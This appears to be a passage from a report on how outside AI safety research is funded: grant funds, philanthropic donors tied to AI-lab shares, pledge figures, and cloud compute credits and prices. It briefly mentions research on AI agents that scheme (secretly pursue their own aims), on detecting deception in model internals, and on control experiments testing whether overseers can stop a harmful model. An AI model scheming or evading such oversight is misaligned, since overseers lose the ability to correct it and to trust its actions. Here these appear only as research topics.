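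At first the donors had the Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, administer the fund. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, Meridian ran the fund independently and had an advisory committee to consult on sharing the results. The first grants went to researchers the fund had approached, to develop new ways of measuring what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are. The fund promised to publish the results on its website. It would pay only for research on models that developers had already deployed, so the findings would come too late to affect the models' release.

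The intermediary, the Meridian Institute (2025), announced on 12 May that it would wind down, citing a decline in upcoming work and a difficult funding environment for American non-profits, though the Forum dates the announcement to June. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, names 11 organisations that share more than $5 million, a mean grant of about $455,000 or slightly more. The fund selected them from over 100 proposals, a success rate of at most 11%. It invited the proposals in late 2024, when Meridian still ran it. Meridian may therefore have done part of the review, so the list is weak evidence of how the Forum chooses grantees on its own.

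The change of manager did not affect where the money came from. Developers paid for part of the fund before and after it, so a grantee's financial independence was limited in both periods. But the fund lost a manager with no stake in the results. Meridian could turn down a project that a developer liked, or accept one that a developer feared, without answering to developers as its founders and members. The Forum's staff do answer to developers in that way, however fair they try to be.

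Agenda independence probably suffered as well. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security, and as the developers' association, it now decides what counts as a bottleneck. In its December announcement, the Forum mentions a rigorous review process but doesn't name the reviewers. It also doesn't repeat the earlier promise to publish results on the fund's website, although it may still intend to publish them.

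These losses matter more here than in the Alignment Project, because many of the fund's grantees test AI systems for danger. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues aims of its own. SecureBio is measuring whether agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. Any of these projects could produce results that embarrass one of the four companies.

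The Forum has given little justification for running the fund itself, beyond saying that Meridian was closing and that it wants to support a lively research community outside the companies. It could easily have made a stronger case. Somebody had to take over at short notice, or the money would have sat idle and applicants would have waited even longer. The Forum already knew the fund, and its members know which technical problems are holding them up. Managing the fund directly also saves the cost of an intermediary.

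All of this is true, but it justifies only a temporary arrangement. Four of the eight backers are not AI developers, and one of them could have run the selection. Alternatively, the Forum could have kept the accounts and let a panel of outsiders, with their names published, choose the grantees. The episode also shows a weakness in relying on intermediaries. Meridian was independent of the AI companies, but it depended on other income unrelated to AI safety, and when that income fell, the fund lost its independence.

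### Matched funding at the US National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that pays for much of the basic research at American universities, has shared the cost of several AI programmes with private partners. In 2019 it launched Fairness in AI with Amazon, and each promised up to $10 million over three years. In 2023 it and Open Philanthropy launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that use machine learning.

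The NSF chose the grantees in both programmes through its ordinary merit review, in which outside scientists assess the proposals and the agency then decides which to fund. Amazon had no role in selecting projects. The NSF expects its grantees to publish their findings and does not ask to approve their papers first.

Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, objected to the Amazon programme in *Nature* in May 2019. He argued that the NSF was lending the legitimacy of its review to a company with a large stake in how society regulates AI. In his view, this weakened public research as a counterweight to industry-funded research. The NSF's answer was already in the programme's terms, under which the agency would make the awards independently, by its usual process.

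Amazon had no vote in the programme, so it could not pick its friends, but Benkler's argument does not depend on that charge. Amazon had helped to choose the topic before anyone submitted a proposal. Its money went to fairness in AI, a problem that better engineering might at least partly solve. A public agency acting alone might have put the same effort into questions less comfortable for a large technology company, such as whether some systems should be on sale at all, though nobody can know what the NSF would have funded otherwise. Still, Amazon paid for only half of the programme, and it is hard to see how a company could contribute to public research with much less influence.

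The objection is weaker against the 2023 programme because Open Philanthropy does not sell AI systems and so had no product whose reputation depended on the results. It did have strong views about which risks matter most, and these surely affected the subject of the call.

The NSF's rule on selection is stricter than the Alignment Project's because it bars donors from scoring proposals. Donors therefore don't need to assure the public that they didn't influence the scores. The Alignment Project could adopt the same rule for any donor that develops AI or sells computing, and it would lose little unless some companies give only because they can have a say in selection.

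| Programme | Who pays | Who selects | Who administers | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Governments, philanthropies, investors and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic | The institute's sponsors and panels; funders may also score | UK AI Security Institute, with Renaissance Philanthropy supporting OpenAI's grant | Grantees, under terms that vary by funder |
| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and four philanthropic donors | Reviewers whom the December 2025 announcement does not name | Meridian Institute until 2025, then the Frontier Model Forum | The fund promised public results in 2024; the 2025 announcement gives no terms |
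| Fairness in AI | NSF and Amazon | NSF | NSF | Grantees |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF and Open Philanthropy | NSF | NSF | Grantees |

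## How independent are philanthropic funders of the AI industry?

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from people or foundations with a financial tie to a frontier developer. Manifund forecasts that Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons will together provide about 73% of this money in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Each of the other three receives money from at least one of two early Anthropic investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn.

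Lab equity means shares in a frontier developer held by a foundation, a donor or an employee. How much it compromises a funder's independence depends mainly on whether the shares pay for the grants and who picks the grantees.

### How the funders choose

Coefficient Giving's own staff choose what it funds. They compare causes by the size of the problem, how many others are already working on it and how much good extra money could do, then look for grantees or run open calls. Since taking its present name in November 2025, the foundation has divided its giving into funds by subject, which other donors can join, and its website invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Newly rich employees of AI companies are obvious potential donors.

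At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, several recommenders read the applications and estimate, for each applicant, how much good the first dollars would do and how quickly the value of further dollars declines. A program then allocates a notional budget in small steps, each time to the applicant for whom the next step is worth most. Suppose a recommender gives 10 points to group A's first $100,000, 4 points to its second $100,000, and 6 points to group B's first $100,000. With $200,000 to spend, the program gives each group $100,000, because B's first $100,000 is worth more than A's second. The donors see the results, decide how much weight to give each recommender, and make the final decision. One enthusiastic recommender can get a group funded even if the others are unimpressed, which helps groups with unpopular views.

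Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded Schmidt Sciences, which mostly funds university scientists through calls for proposals. In 2025 its AI safety programme gave $10 million to 27 projects. Many of these scientists have university salaries, so they depend less on the funder than a small non-profit that pays all its staff from one grant does.

### The investors in Anthropic's first round

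Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021, and Moskovitz and Schmidt also invested. So three of the men who now fund much of the outside research on AI safety were early investors in one of the companies which that research examines.

The money for the grants did not necessarily come from Anthropic shares. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and Tallinn first became rich through Skype. Schmidt made his at Google, which is also a frontier AI developer, so the source of his wealth does little to show that he is independent of the industry.

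Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have done the most to address the conflict. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that they moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit they have not named in 2025, and that their spokesperson told the New York Times they did so to avoid profiting from it personally. This was a sacrifice, because the share price has risen since. The move removes their personal financial interest in Anthropic's success, but if the non-profit still holds the shares, it has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Because the non-profit is unnamed, outsiders cannot check whether it has sold any shares or whether it funds AI safety.

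Tallinn's financial interest in Anthropic does not easily explain his public position. In 2023 he told Semafor that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that Anthropic also added to the spread of the technology. He had hoped to steer AI companies towards caution by investing in them, but thought this strategy had largely failed. The same year he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which would have applied to Anthropic as well.

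Coefficient Giving also has a family tie to Anthropic. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Alexander Berger now runs Coefficient, but the tie is older than Anthropic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed on its page about the grant that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Few funders are this candid. Disclosure lets readers take such ties into account when they judge a decision, but a small circle of friends still made this one.

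Karnofsky led the work on the February 2026 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. According to Transformer, the policy recommends that developers commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky then pointed out on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety research and could become major donors to the non-profits best suited to be reviewers. A non-profit that owns no Anthropic shares but depends on gifts from Anthropic's staff might satisfy the rule's wording but not its purpose.

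### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is much closer to a developer than any of these donors, because it controls OpenAI and appoints its board. It received a 26% stake when OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) in October 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that the foundation's latest tax filing valued its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It began that year with about $14 million.

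Bret Taylor chairs both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the foundation's programme on AI resilience, and Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, leads its work with civil society, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation's head of life sciences, Jacob Trefethen, came from Coefficient Giving. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher in the 2017 disclosure, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. He knows the technical problems as well as almost anyone, but he used to work at OpenAI.

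In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor (2025) presents the non-profit's double role as an advantage. The non-profit keeps its authority over the company, whose charter requires safety decisions to follow the mission of benefiting humanity, and has more to give away as the company grows. This argument is serious because the non-profit could replace the directors if it thought OpenAI reckless, while an ordinary foundation could only sell its shares or complain.

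However, the same arrangement makes restraint expensive for the foundation, because delaying a profitable model for a year would probably reduce the value of nearly everything it owns. A researcher funded by the foundation has little financial independence from OpenAI, whatever the foundation's intentions, because the company's owner is paying her.

In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 community non-profits, which may use any company's AI tools or none (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). The foundation has therefore shown that it can let recipients set their own priorities. But a local newspaper or arts centre is unlikely to publish a test that delays one of OpenAI's products. The foundation could offer the same freedom to safety researchers, for whom it would matter more because their findings could cause such a delay.

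### Anthropic's listing and the new pledges

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as photographs in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* show. The listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a portion worth $112 billion at the offer price. That implies the founders hold about $20 billion each on average and would keep about $4 billion, so they will still have a personal interest in the share price.

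In October, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) describes as a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. The fund may give to non-profits or directly to groups of people, and Anthropic says the shares will not pay for lobbying or political donations. The fund is closer to a corporate giving department than to a separate charity, so a grant from it is no more independent of Anthropic than a grant from the company itself.

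Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* reports that shareholders still had to approve the fund when Anthropic announced it, and that the company promised to publish the rules for governing it over the following months. It was also unclear how the fund would turn shares into cash. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the fund's stake may grow by two percentage points each time Anthropic's valuation rises by more than 50% over the offer price of $83 a share. The fund would own 7% of the company after the first threshold, about $124.50 a share. A rising share price would therefore make the fund's stake more valuable and could also increase its size.

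Employees are the third source of money. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that a long-serving employee gives to charity, and one for every share given by newer staff. If a long-serving employee gives $1 million in shares to a safety non-profit, Anthropic adds $3 million, so three-quarters of the money comes from the company, although the non-profit might think of it as a private individual's gift. TechCrunch estimates that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic's match could reach $53 billion.

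Anthropic says all these promises together cover about 20% of its shares (Business Standard, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund*, 2026). At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares are worth about $300 billion.

### How much of it is for safety research?

Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic has published how much of these pledges is for outside safety research. Much of the money will go to other causes, and most of it has not yet been paid out.

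| Donor | Pledge | What has happened so far | Share for AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion with no deadline; at least $1 billion for 2026 | $1 billion approved, hundreds of millions paid | No published figure |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $75 billion | Shares set aside | No published figure |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their equity, about $112 billion | A promise, with timing up to each founder | Each founder decides |
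| Anthropic's employees, with the match | About $76 billion | Many cannot give most of their shares until spring 2027 | Each employee decides |

WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the foundation pledged $25 billion in October 2025 for health and AI resilience, without dividing the sum between them or setting a time frame. At $1 billion a year, the money would take 25 years to spend. AI resilience includes making models safer, but also protecting young users and preparing for epidemics, whether or not AI contributed to them.

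The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion pledge for 2026 covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes as well as AI safety. The foundation had approved $1 billion over the eight months to early December and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). If Manifund's forecast of $250 million for AI safety is right, safety accounts for about a quarter of the pledge.

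The OpenAI Foundation's earlier grants were much smaller. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million, including $1 million to the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for alignment research. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, nearly all of it to community groups. Its annual giving has grown sharply, but $1 billion is only 0.6% of the $167 billion it held. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. If it were, American law would require it to pay out roughly 5% of its investments each year, or over $8 billion.

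Anthropic has said even less about safety research. Its main example of what the new fund might support is work on the effects of AI on jobs, to which it had already committed $200 million. It says its safety research will largely continue inside the company. The founders have not divided their pledges by cause either, and the US Treasury Secretary says at least one plans to give to a savings programme for American children.

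The employees are the most likely source of grants for independent research. TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggest that the employees will favour AI safety and groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where a donation does the most good. But some will put their shares in a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor gets a tax deduction immediately and can recommend grants later, so the shares count as donated even if no researcher has received anything.

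Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, warns that giving money away is hard and that people don't automatically do it because they have money. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but Stan notes that this projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Even if Berger is right, the figure covers giving to all causes, of which AI safety is only one.

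### What an 80% fall would do

A fund's yearly budget is the value of its stake in the company times the proportion it pays out. If Anthropic's fund held 5% of the company, and the company were worth $1.5 trillion, the stake would be worth $75 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, as a private foundation would, it would give $3.75 billion a year, about twice what Manifund expects all philanthropies to give to AI safety in 2026.

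If the share price fell by 80%, the stake would be worth $15 billion and the payout would drop to $750 million. If a tenth of the payout went to safety research both before and after the fall, the field's funding from this source would drop from $375 million a year to $75 million. That $300 million drop is at least twice what governments spent on AI safety in 2025.

The fund could protect itself by selling shares early and buying other assets. The table's figures are based on those assets keeping their value, and they exclude tax and the effect of large sales on the share price.

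| Shares sold before the fall | Value of the fund afterwards | Yearly payout at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15 billion | $750 million |
| Half | $45 billion | $2.25 billion |
| All | $75 billion | $3.75 billion |

Three-year grants would make the problem worse for a fund that had sold none of its shares. If it had promised $3.75 billion a year for three years, it would owe $11.25 billion, three-quarters of what it had left. It would have to either sell most of its shares at the bottom of the market or break its promises, in which case the researchers would lose their jobs.

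A fall of this size is severe but plausible. The share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell by about three-quarters between September 2021 and November 2022, though it later recovered. Anthropic's valuation has risen very fast. Transformer estimated the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion when investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, and nine months later they were worth about three times as much.

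A crash in AI shares would also hit several funders at once. Anthropic's fund, its founders and its 5,300 employees all hold the same stock, and a collapse in its price would probably also reduce the value of OpenAI and therefore the OpenAI Foundation's assets. Having thousands of separate donors does make research agendas more independent, because a researcher whom one donor turns down can ask another. But it protects her budget much less if every donor's wealth depends on the same industry.

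### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, the large donor that the field lost in 2022, opened in February of that year and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, across AI safety, pandemics and other risks to humanity's future. By September it had committed about $160 million. FTX ran out of money in early November, and the fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

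The fund had no large endowment and relied on the wealth of FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. When FTX went bankrupt, grantees who had hired people on the basis of promised grants had no money to pay them. Grants already paid were also at risk, because FTX had misused its customers' deposits and the bankruptcy estate sought to recover the gifts.

Open Philanthropy, the field's other large funder, could not easily fill the gap. It invited stranded grantees to apply, but it also paused most new commitments in the part of its giving that included AI safety. Meta's shares were near their lowest point that month, so Moskovitz had less to give. The fraud and the slump in technology shares coincided by chance, but a slump in the AI industry would reduce the wealth of today's main donors at the same time.

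Bankman-Fried was another safety donor who had invested in Anthropic, leading its $580 million funding round in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the FTX stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors.

Anthropic's money is safer than FTX's was once it has been paid out. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations from shares that employees had earned honestly. But a grant promised for next year from unsold shares could still fall through if the shares lost their value, however honestly they were earned. The people who lost their funding when FTX collapsed in November 2022 had mostly been relying on promises.

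### Can a grantee call for limits on its donor's company?

A non-profit funded by donors who hold Anthropic shares could shrink its own budget by campaigning for a law that limits the training of new models. If the law passes and cuts Anthropic's value by 20%, a donor whose wealth is entirely in Anthropic shares will have 20% less to give.

Grantees have a rather weak financial incentive to protect the share price of a company in which their donor holds stock. Few non-profits can expect to move the share price of a trillion-dollar company, and a group with a $5 million grant would lose only $1 million if the donor cut every grant by a fifth. The industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe is a stronger pressure. A donor who made her fortune at Anthropic probably believes that the company is good for the world, so she will think a group that wants to stop its work is mistaken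 and be less likely to fund it.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted in Transformer, predicted that donors from the AI industry would be reluctant to act against the industry their money comes from and would favour charities aligned with their interests. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group because the foundation serves Anthropic's interests. Karnofsky prefers measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. He defends this as pragmatic, since companies are more likely to adopt such measures, but one would also expect an Anthropic employee to prefer them.

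None of this proves much about Coefficient's motives. It turns down many groups, and its staff could think that street protests are a poor use of money. Outsiders can't tell a refusal on those grounds from one meant to protect Anthropic. Elmore's accusation would be more convincing if Coefficient had funded similar campaigns against other industries' products, or against OpenAI but never Anthropic.

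Moskovitz and Tuna have put their Anthropic stake beyond personal use, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of theirs. These steps are a good answer to a charge of greed, but they don't address the bias that comes from sincere belief in the company, which may be strongest in a founder who has given up 80% of her shares.

The best evidence in the donors' favour is that some of their grantees criticise the industry, and even the donors themselves. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, yet it published Elmore's accusation against Coefficient and disclosed the tie in the same article. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match the first $1.6 million that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised in its 2025 appeal. The institute wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, and such a halt would end Anthropic's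 main business. Tallinn has thus helped to pay for a campaign against his own investment, which is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the argument.

Redwood's investigation of OpenAI's agents is weaker evidence of independence, because Coefficient's ties are to Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. A better test would be a critical report on Anthropic from a group funded by Anthropic's employees. That test is still to come because most of their money has not arrived yet.

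The last defence of accepting money linked to lab equity is that there is too little other money. Governments spend much less than philanthropies, and much of their spending goes to their own institutes. Astralis, which takes no money from the major AI companies or their staff, accounts for only about 5% of the philanthropic total expected in 2026. If every researcher turned down money linked to lab equity, many would have to stop work, and the developers would face less outside scrutiny.

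This is a good reason to accept the money, but it does not make the recipients independent. Small funders without ties to the industry, such as Astralis, are more valuable than their budgets suggest, because a group that wants to criticize every developer needs at least one donor who would lose nothing by it. Berger says there is a lot of room for other funders and does not expect Coefficient to dominate giving. Independence would benefit most if some of the new funders had made their money outside AI.

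## What do cloud providers give, and on what terms?

Cloud providers mostly give computing time, not cash, and they can usually take back whatever a researcher has not yet spent.

### Why safety researchers rent computers

Researchers can get a model's answers through an API, but many safety experiments need more than that. To look for signs of deception in a model's internal calculations, a team has to load the weights onto chips it controls. To test whether training can remove a dangerous behavior, it has to train a model to have the behavior, try to remove it, and repeat both steps enough times to rule out chance. Control experiments, which test whether overseers can stop a model from doing harm even when it tries to, also take many runs.

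A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can hold a model with about a trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), at one byte each. It costs several hundred thousand dollars, and it needs power, cooling and staff even when idle. Grant rules also favour renting. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, a grant can pay for cloud computing but not for capital equipment meant for long-term use. A team that buys a smaller machine has to deduct its resale value from the claim. Renting is sensible for a six-month project, but it leaves the team without a computer when the grant ends.

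### How credits work

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, runs a standing credit programme for academics. It limits students to $5,000 in credits but sets no limit for faculty and research staff. AWS usually takes 90 to 120 days to review a proposal.

AWS gives each successful applicant a balance in dollars and deducts its charges as she runs machines. Under AWS's general terms, last updated in December 2024, research credits expire after a year, have no cash value and cannot be transferred, and AWS may cancel them at any time. The researcher must also register a credit card, which AWS charges once the credits run out, so an experiment left running over a weekend can cost her money. Large institutions also struggle to use credits before they expire. Indiana University's *Accelerating Research Innovation via AWS Sandbox* invited faculty to use up "expiring, unallocated"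 credits by September 2026.

Unless AWS agrees otherwise, its credits do not cover upfront fees or purchases through its Marketplace, where it bills for other companies' models. Start-ups in its Activate programme can spend credits on those models through AWS's Bedrock service, but the research terms contain no such exception. An academic who wants to compare several companies' models on Bedrock may therefore need AWS's permission to pay with credits.

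Two of the general terms affect what recipients can publish. Recipients may not disclose the credits publicly without AWS's written consent, although journals commonly expect authors to declare this kind of support. AWS presumably agrees when asked. Recipients must also keep secret anything they learn about AWS's services by using them, including anything about security. Read literally, this secrecy term could stop a researcher from publishing a flaw she found in one of Amazon's own models while using Amazon's credits. It doesn't seem to cover findings about an outside model that runs on AWS's machines, and there is no sign that AWS has used it against a safety researcher.

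### What does $100,000 buy?

The simplest way to rent is on demand, paying by the hour with no commitment. In March 2026, Holori's *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price* listed AWS's machine with eight B200s at $113.93 an hour, or $14.24 per chip. At that price, $100,000 in credits buys about 7,020 chip-hours, enough to run the whole machine for about 37 days.

Older chips are cheaper. Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* listed the equivalent machine with H100s, the previous generation, at $55.04 an hour in April. AWS also sells spare capacity at a discount on a spot market, but can reclaim the machine at short notice. DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge* showed June spot prices for the H100 machine ranging from $16.53 in one part of an AWS region to $54.38 in another. A researcher whose program saves its progress and can restart anywhere may get three times as many hours for her credits.

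Reserving chips in advance costs less than renting them on demand, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, but AWS charges the fee up front, so credits probably cannot cover it. Credits also cannot be spent at a cheaper competitor such as Nebius, whose prices from October 2026 appear in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

| Chip and terms | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for $100,000 | Do AWS research credits cover it? |
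|---|---|---|---|
| B200, AWS on demand | $14.24 | 7,020 | Yes |
| B200, AWS reserved | $12.36 | 8,090 | Probably not |
| B200, Nebius on demand | $8.50 | 11,760 | No |
| H100, AWS on demand | $6.88 | 14,530 | Yes |
| H100, AWS spot, cheapest location | $2.07 | 48,400 | Yes |

The 7,020 hours would cover 36 experiments in which a team retrains an existing model for a day on all eight chips, or about five weeks of work on the internals of a large open-weight model. Khandelwal and colleagues found in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) that four chips could train Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, from scratch in 18 days, which is 1,728 chip-hours. The credits would therefore pay for training four such models even if a B200 were no faster than the chips in that study.

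Training a frontier model is far out of reach. A B200 can perform about 2.2 × 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a real job might achieve 40% of that. Over 7,020 hours this comes to roughly 2.2 × 10^22 operations, about 1/4,500 of the threshold in California's law. Outsiders who want to know how a dangerous behaviour develops during training therefore have to rely on a developer, or study small models and hope that large ones behave similarly.

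A fixed sum also buys less when prices rise. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported that the hourly price of a reserved machine with eight H200s, an improved version of the H100, rose from $34.61 to $39.80. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) then reported a second rise, from 1 July, to $47.76, 38% above the original price. AWS's on-demand price for H100s was the same in June as in April, so the increases had not yet affected credit holders. That may soon change, since market rents for B200s had more than doubled since January, according to investors' figures in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

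### What the gift costs AWS

AWS does not publish what it costs to run a chip, but its discounts suggest an upper limit. A customer who commits to the B200 machine for three years pays $49.22 an hour, 57% less than the on-demand price. If AWS doesn't lose money on that customer, supplying $100,000 in credits costs it at most about $43,000, not counting any sales it loses because the machines are in use.

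The credits are also worth less than $100,000 to the researcher. With cash, she could rent the same 7,020 B200-hours from Nebius for about $60,000. The difference is larger for H100s. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that they rented for $2.74 an hour in October on an index of smaller cloud companies. At that price, the 14,530 hours that the credits buy at AWS would cost about $40,000. These comparisons are rough because the prices come from different months and the services are not identical. Still, a donor choosing between $100,000 in AWS credits and $60,000 in cash should probably give the cash.

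AWS has a commercial reason to prefer credits. Its terms describe them "merely as a means to provide an incentive to use our Services", and its research programme invites academics to test whether they should move their work to the cloud. The University of Washington eScience Institute's *AWS Cloud Credits for Research* asks for projects that are new to AWS. A laboratory that has spent a year building its software around one provider will often stay as a paying customer. This is ordinary marketing, and it gives AWS no reason to care what the research finds.

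### What the Alignment Project and academics receive

If the institute split AWS's credits of up to £5 million evenly among the Alignment Project's 60 grants, each team would get about £83,000 ($111,000), close to the example above, though the actual split is surely uneven. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), John Davies of AWS said the credits would let researchers run control experiments and stress-test the safety of models.

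UK AISI told applicants in August 2025 that it would explain later how it would allocate the AWS credits. It is therefore unclear whether AWS's general terms on expiry, cancellation and secrecy apply to grantees, or whether the institute negotiated more lenient ones. The institute also has a budget with other providers, so a team that loses AWS's support might be able to move. Transformer named Anthropic as a second source of computing at the launch. Microsoft joined in 2026, but the UK government did not say how much the company would give or in what form.

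Google offers cloud credits of up to $5,000 to faculty and $1,000 to PhD students. $5,000 buys about 3,700 hours on one of Google's own recent AI chips, at the $1.35 hourly rate for customers who accept a flexible start time. Google's TPU Research Cloud lends these chips for free and expects researchers to share their results openly and give Google feedback. A team whose software runs on Nvidia chips may have to rewrite it first. Microsoft's Accelerating Foundation Models Research programme gives selected academics access to models on its Azure cloud, including OpenAI's. Academics who accept may end up studying the products of OpenAI, in which Microsoft owns a large stake.

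### When the provider owns part of a developer

The largest providers invest in the developers that rent their computers. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google owned about 14% of the company in early 2025. Both supply the chips Anthropic trains its models on. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the reorganisation of October 2025, when OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. In November 2025, however, Amazon agreed to sell OpenAI $38 billion of computing, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

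When the developer grows, a provider in this position earns money from both its shares and the rent. Suppose a researcher uses AWS credits to test an Anthropic model and finds that it helps users make weapons. If customers leave as a result, Amazon's stake in Anthropic loses value and Anthropic may rent fewer machines. Amazon could then decline to renew her credits. AWS asks people who apply for more credits to report the outcomes of their earlier work, so it would probably know what she found.

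Cloud providers have an even clearer interest in regulation, because a law that capped the computing used to train a model would reduce sales for every large cloud company. A research group that argues for such a cap while relying on cloud credits therefore has a conflict of interest, even if its provider owns no shares in any AI developer.

Amazon owns part of Anthropic, but that does not mean Anthropic decides who gets AWS credits. Nor does the stake imply that Amazon has a clear preference about results on OpenAI's models, since a bad result might help Anthropic but hurt OpenAI, a large AWS customer. As with developers' own gifts, the conflict of interest is serious mainly for evaluations of models that the provider sells, hosts or partly owns. For those studies, an outside funder could pay cash for computing from a different company.

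### How far behind are the universities?

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies' models in 2021 had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a shift this large is unlikely to be due to how the data were sampled.

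Khandelwal and colleagues also surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions and found that most had no budget for cloud computing. The sample is small, and researchers who feel short of computing power may have been more likely to respond. For researchers without a budget, a $100,000 credit would be a large change, even if it is trivial compared with what an AI developer spends.

### Can public computers replace credits?

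Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is the strongest British alternative. It cost £225 million, opened fully in July 2025 and has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. At AWS's on-demand price for H100s, the whole £5 million credit for the Alignment Project would run about 110 chips for a year, 2% of the number in Isambard-AI. The machine is part of a larger programme. The government had committed over £2.5 billion to computing, including another supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic*. But safety researchers share Isambard-AI with people working on medicines, materials and the climate. It is also much smaller than the cluster of one company, xAI, which had 200,000 chips by March 2025.

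UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, allocates much of the time on such machines through calls for proposals. The entry-level route has offered up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, which would cost about $69,000 on demand at AWS. Researchers who get this time have no obligations to a cloud company, but they must finish quickly and their work must fit government priorities.

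The US National AI Research Resource depends more on companies. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024 for US-based researchers and teachers, and gave early priority to work on safe and trustworthy AI. It combines government supercomputers with private gifts. Microsoft pledged $20 million in Azure credits and Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software. AWS, Google and more than a dozen others also took part. Microsoft's gift would pay for about 160 B200s for a year at AWS's on-demand price. A federal agency chooses the projects, as in the foundation's programme with Amazon, but it cannot make a company renew its gift.

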